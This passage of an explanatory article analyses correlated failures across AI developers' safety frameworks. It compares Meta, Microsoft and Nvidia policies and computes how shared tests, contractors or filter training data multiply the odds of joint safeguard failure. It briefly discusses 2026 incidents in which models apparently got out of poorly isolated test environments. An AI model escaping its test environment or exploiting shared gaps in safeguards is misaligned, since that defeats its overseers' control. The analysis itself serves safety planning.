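| 1, 4, 9, 16 (joint failures are much worse) | 0.52 | 1.60 |

The first row describes extinction, and perhaps also a model that helps someone build a weapon, since one such model is enough. The last row applies to disruptions in which one developer's model can replace another's. If one company has to withdraw its model after a failure, hospitals and banks that relied on it can switch to another company's, unless every company withdraws its model in the same week.

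So both sides could be right about the arithmetic. They disagree about whether a single failure would be recoverable, and the answer may differ from one danger to another. A developer might reasonably want its protections against a runaway model to match the best available, but its cybersecurity to differ from its rivals'.

The calculation also assumes that copying doesn't change the quality of the safeguards, but it may. If the shared safeguard fails half as often as the ones it replaces, the chance of at least one failure and the chance that all four fail both drop to 5 percent, but the chance that all four fail is still 500 times higher than with unrelated safeguards. If copying spreads a safeguard that fails 40 percent of the time, both chances are higher than with unrelated safeguards.

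### How much developers actually share

Real developers fall between the two extremes. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared differ on what to do with a dangerous model. Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level. Microsoft would require further review and safeguards. Nvidia would let a model at its highest risk level proceed if an independent committee approved a detailed risk assessment. Because the rules differ, a mistake in one wouldn't necessarily appear in the others.

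But a small shared weakness makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose each developer's 10 percent chance of failing includes a 1 percent chance of a common fault that makes all four fail. The chance of at least one failure falls only slightly, from 34 to 32 percent, but the chance that all four fail rises a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1 percent. If the common fault accounts for half of the 10 percent, the chance of at least one failure is 23 percent and the chance that all four fail is 5 percent.

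Several developers could end up with the same fault because they all use the same test, share a piece of software, or hire the same outside firm to test their models. If that firm forgot to cut a test environment off from the internet, it might make the same error for each client. A developer would then face a risk that isn't covered in its own framework.

The break-ins of 2026 raise this possibility, but two developers having them doesn't establish that a shared contractor was involved in either. Whether two incidents suggest a common cause depends on how likely each developer was to have one, which nobody knows. If each of four developers had an independent 10 percent chance of such an incident during the year, the chance that two or more would have one is about 5 percent, and a common cause would be worth suspecting. If each had a 50 percent chance because testing powerful agents was that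 hazardous, the chance would be 69 percent, and two incidents would be unremarkable.

Investigators would have to establish who built each test environment, who configured its internet connection, and whether the same error let the models out. They would also have to distinguish a contractor's mistake from a developer's. A contractor might supply the same sound environment to two companies, and staff at each company might then open a connection that should have stayed closed. Even without a contractor, both companies might have relied on the same mistaken assumption about what a model would try.

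The arithmetic leaves out one advantage of sharing safeguards. When a shared safeguard fails at one developer first, the others learn that they have the same weakness and may have time to fix it. They would learn less from the failure if their safeguards were unrelated. This advantage depends on the first developer disclosing what went wrong, and on the failures not happening all at once.

Different practices give researchers something to compare. If every developer adopts the same test on the same date, nobody can observe what happens without it. When two developers use different methods to test for the same danger, one may find an ability that the other missed in a similar model, and both can then improve.

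The same reasoning applies inside a single company. Bengio and colleagues write that preventing some harms may require several layers of safeguards because no individual safeguard is reliable. These layers could include a model trained to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users' activity. If four layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets past all of them when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attacks. A developer that trains its filter on the same examples it used to teach the model to refuse may therefore have fewer independent layers than its framework lists.
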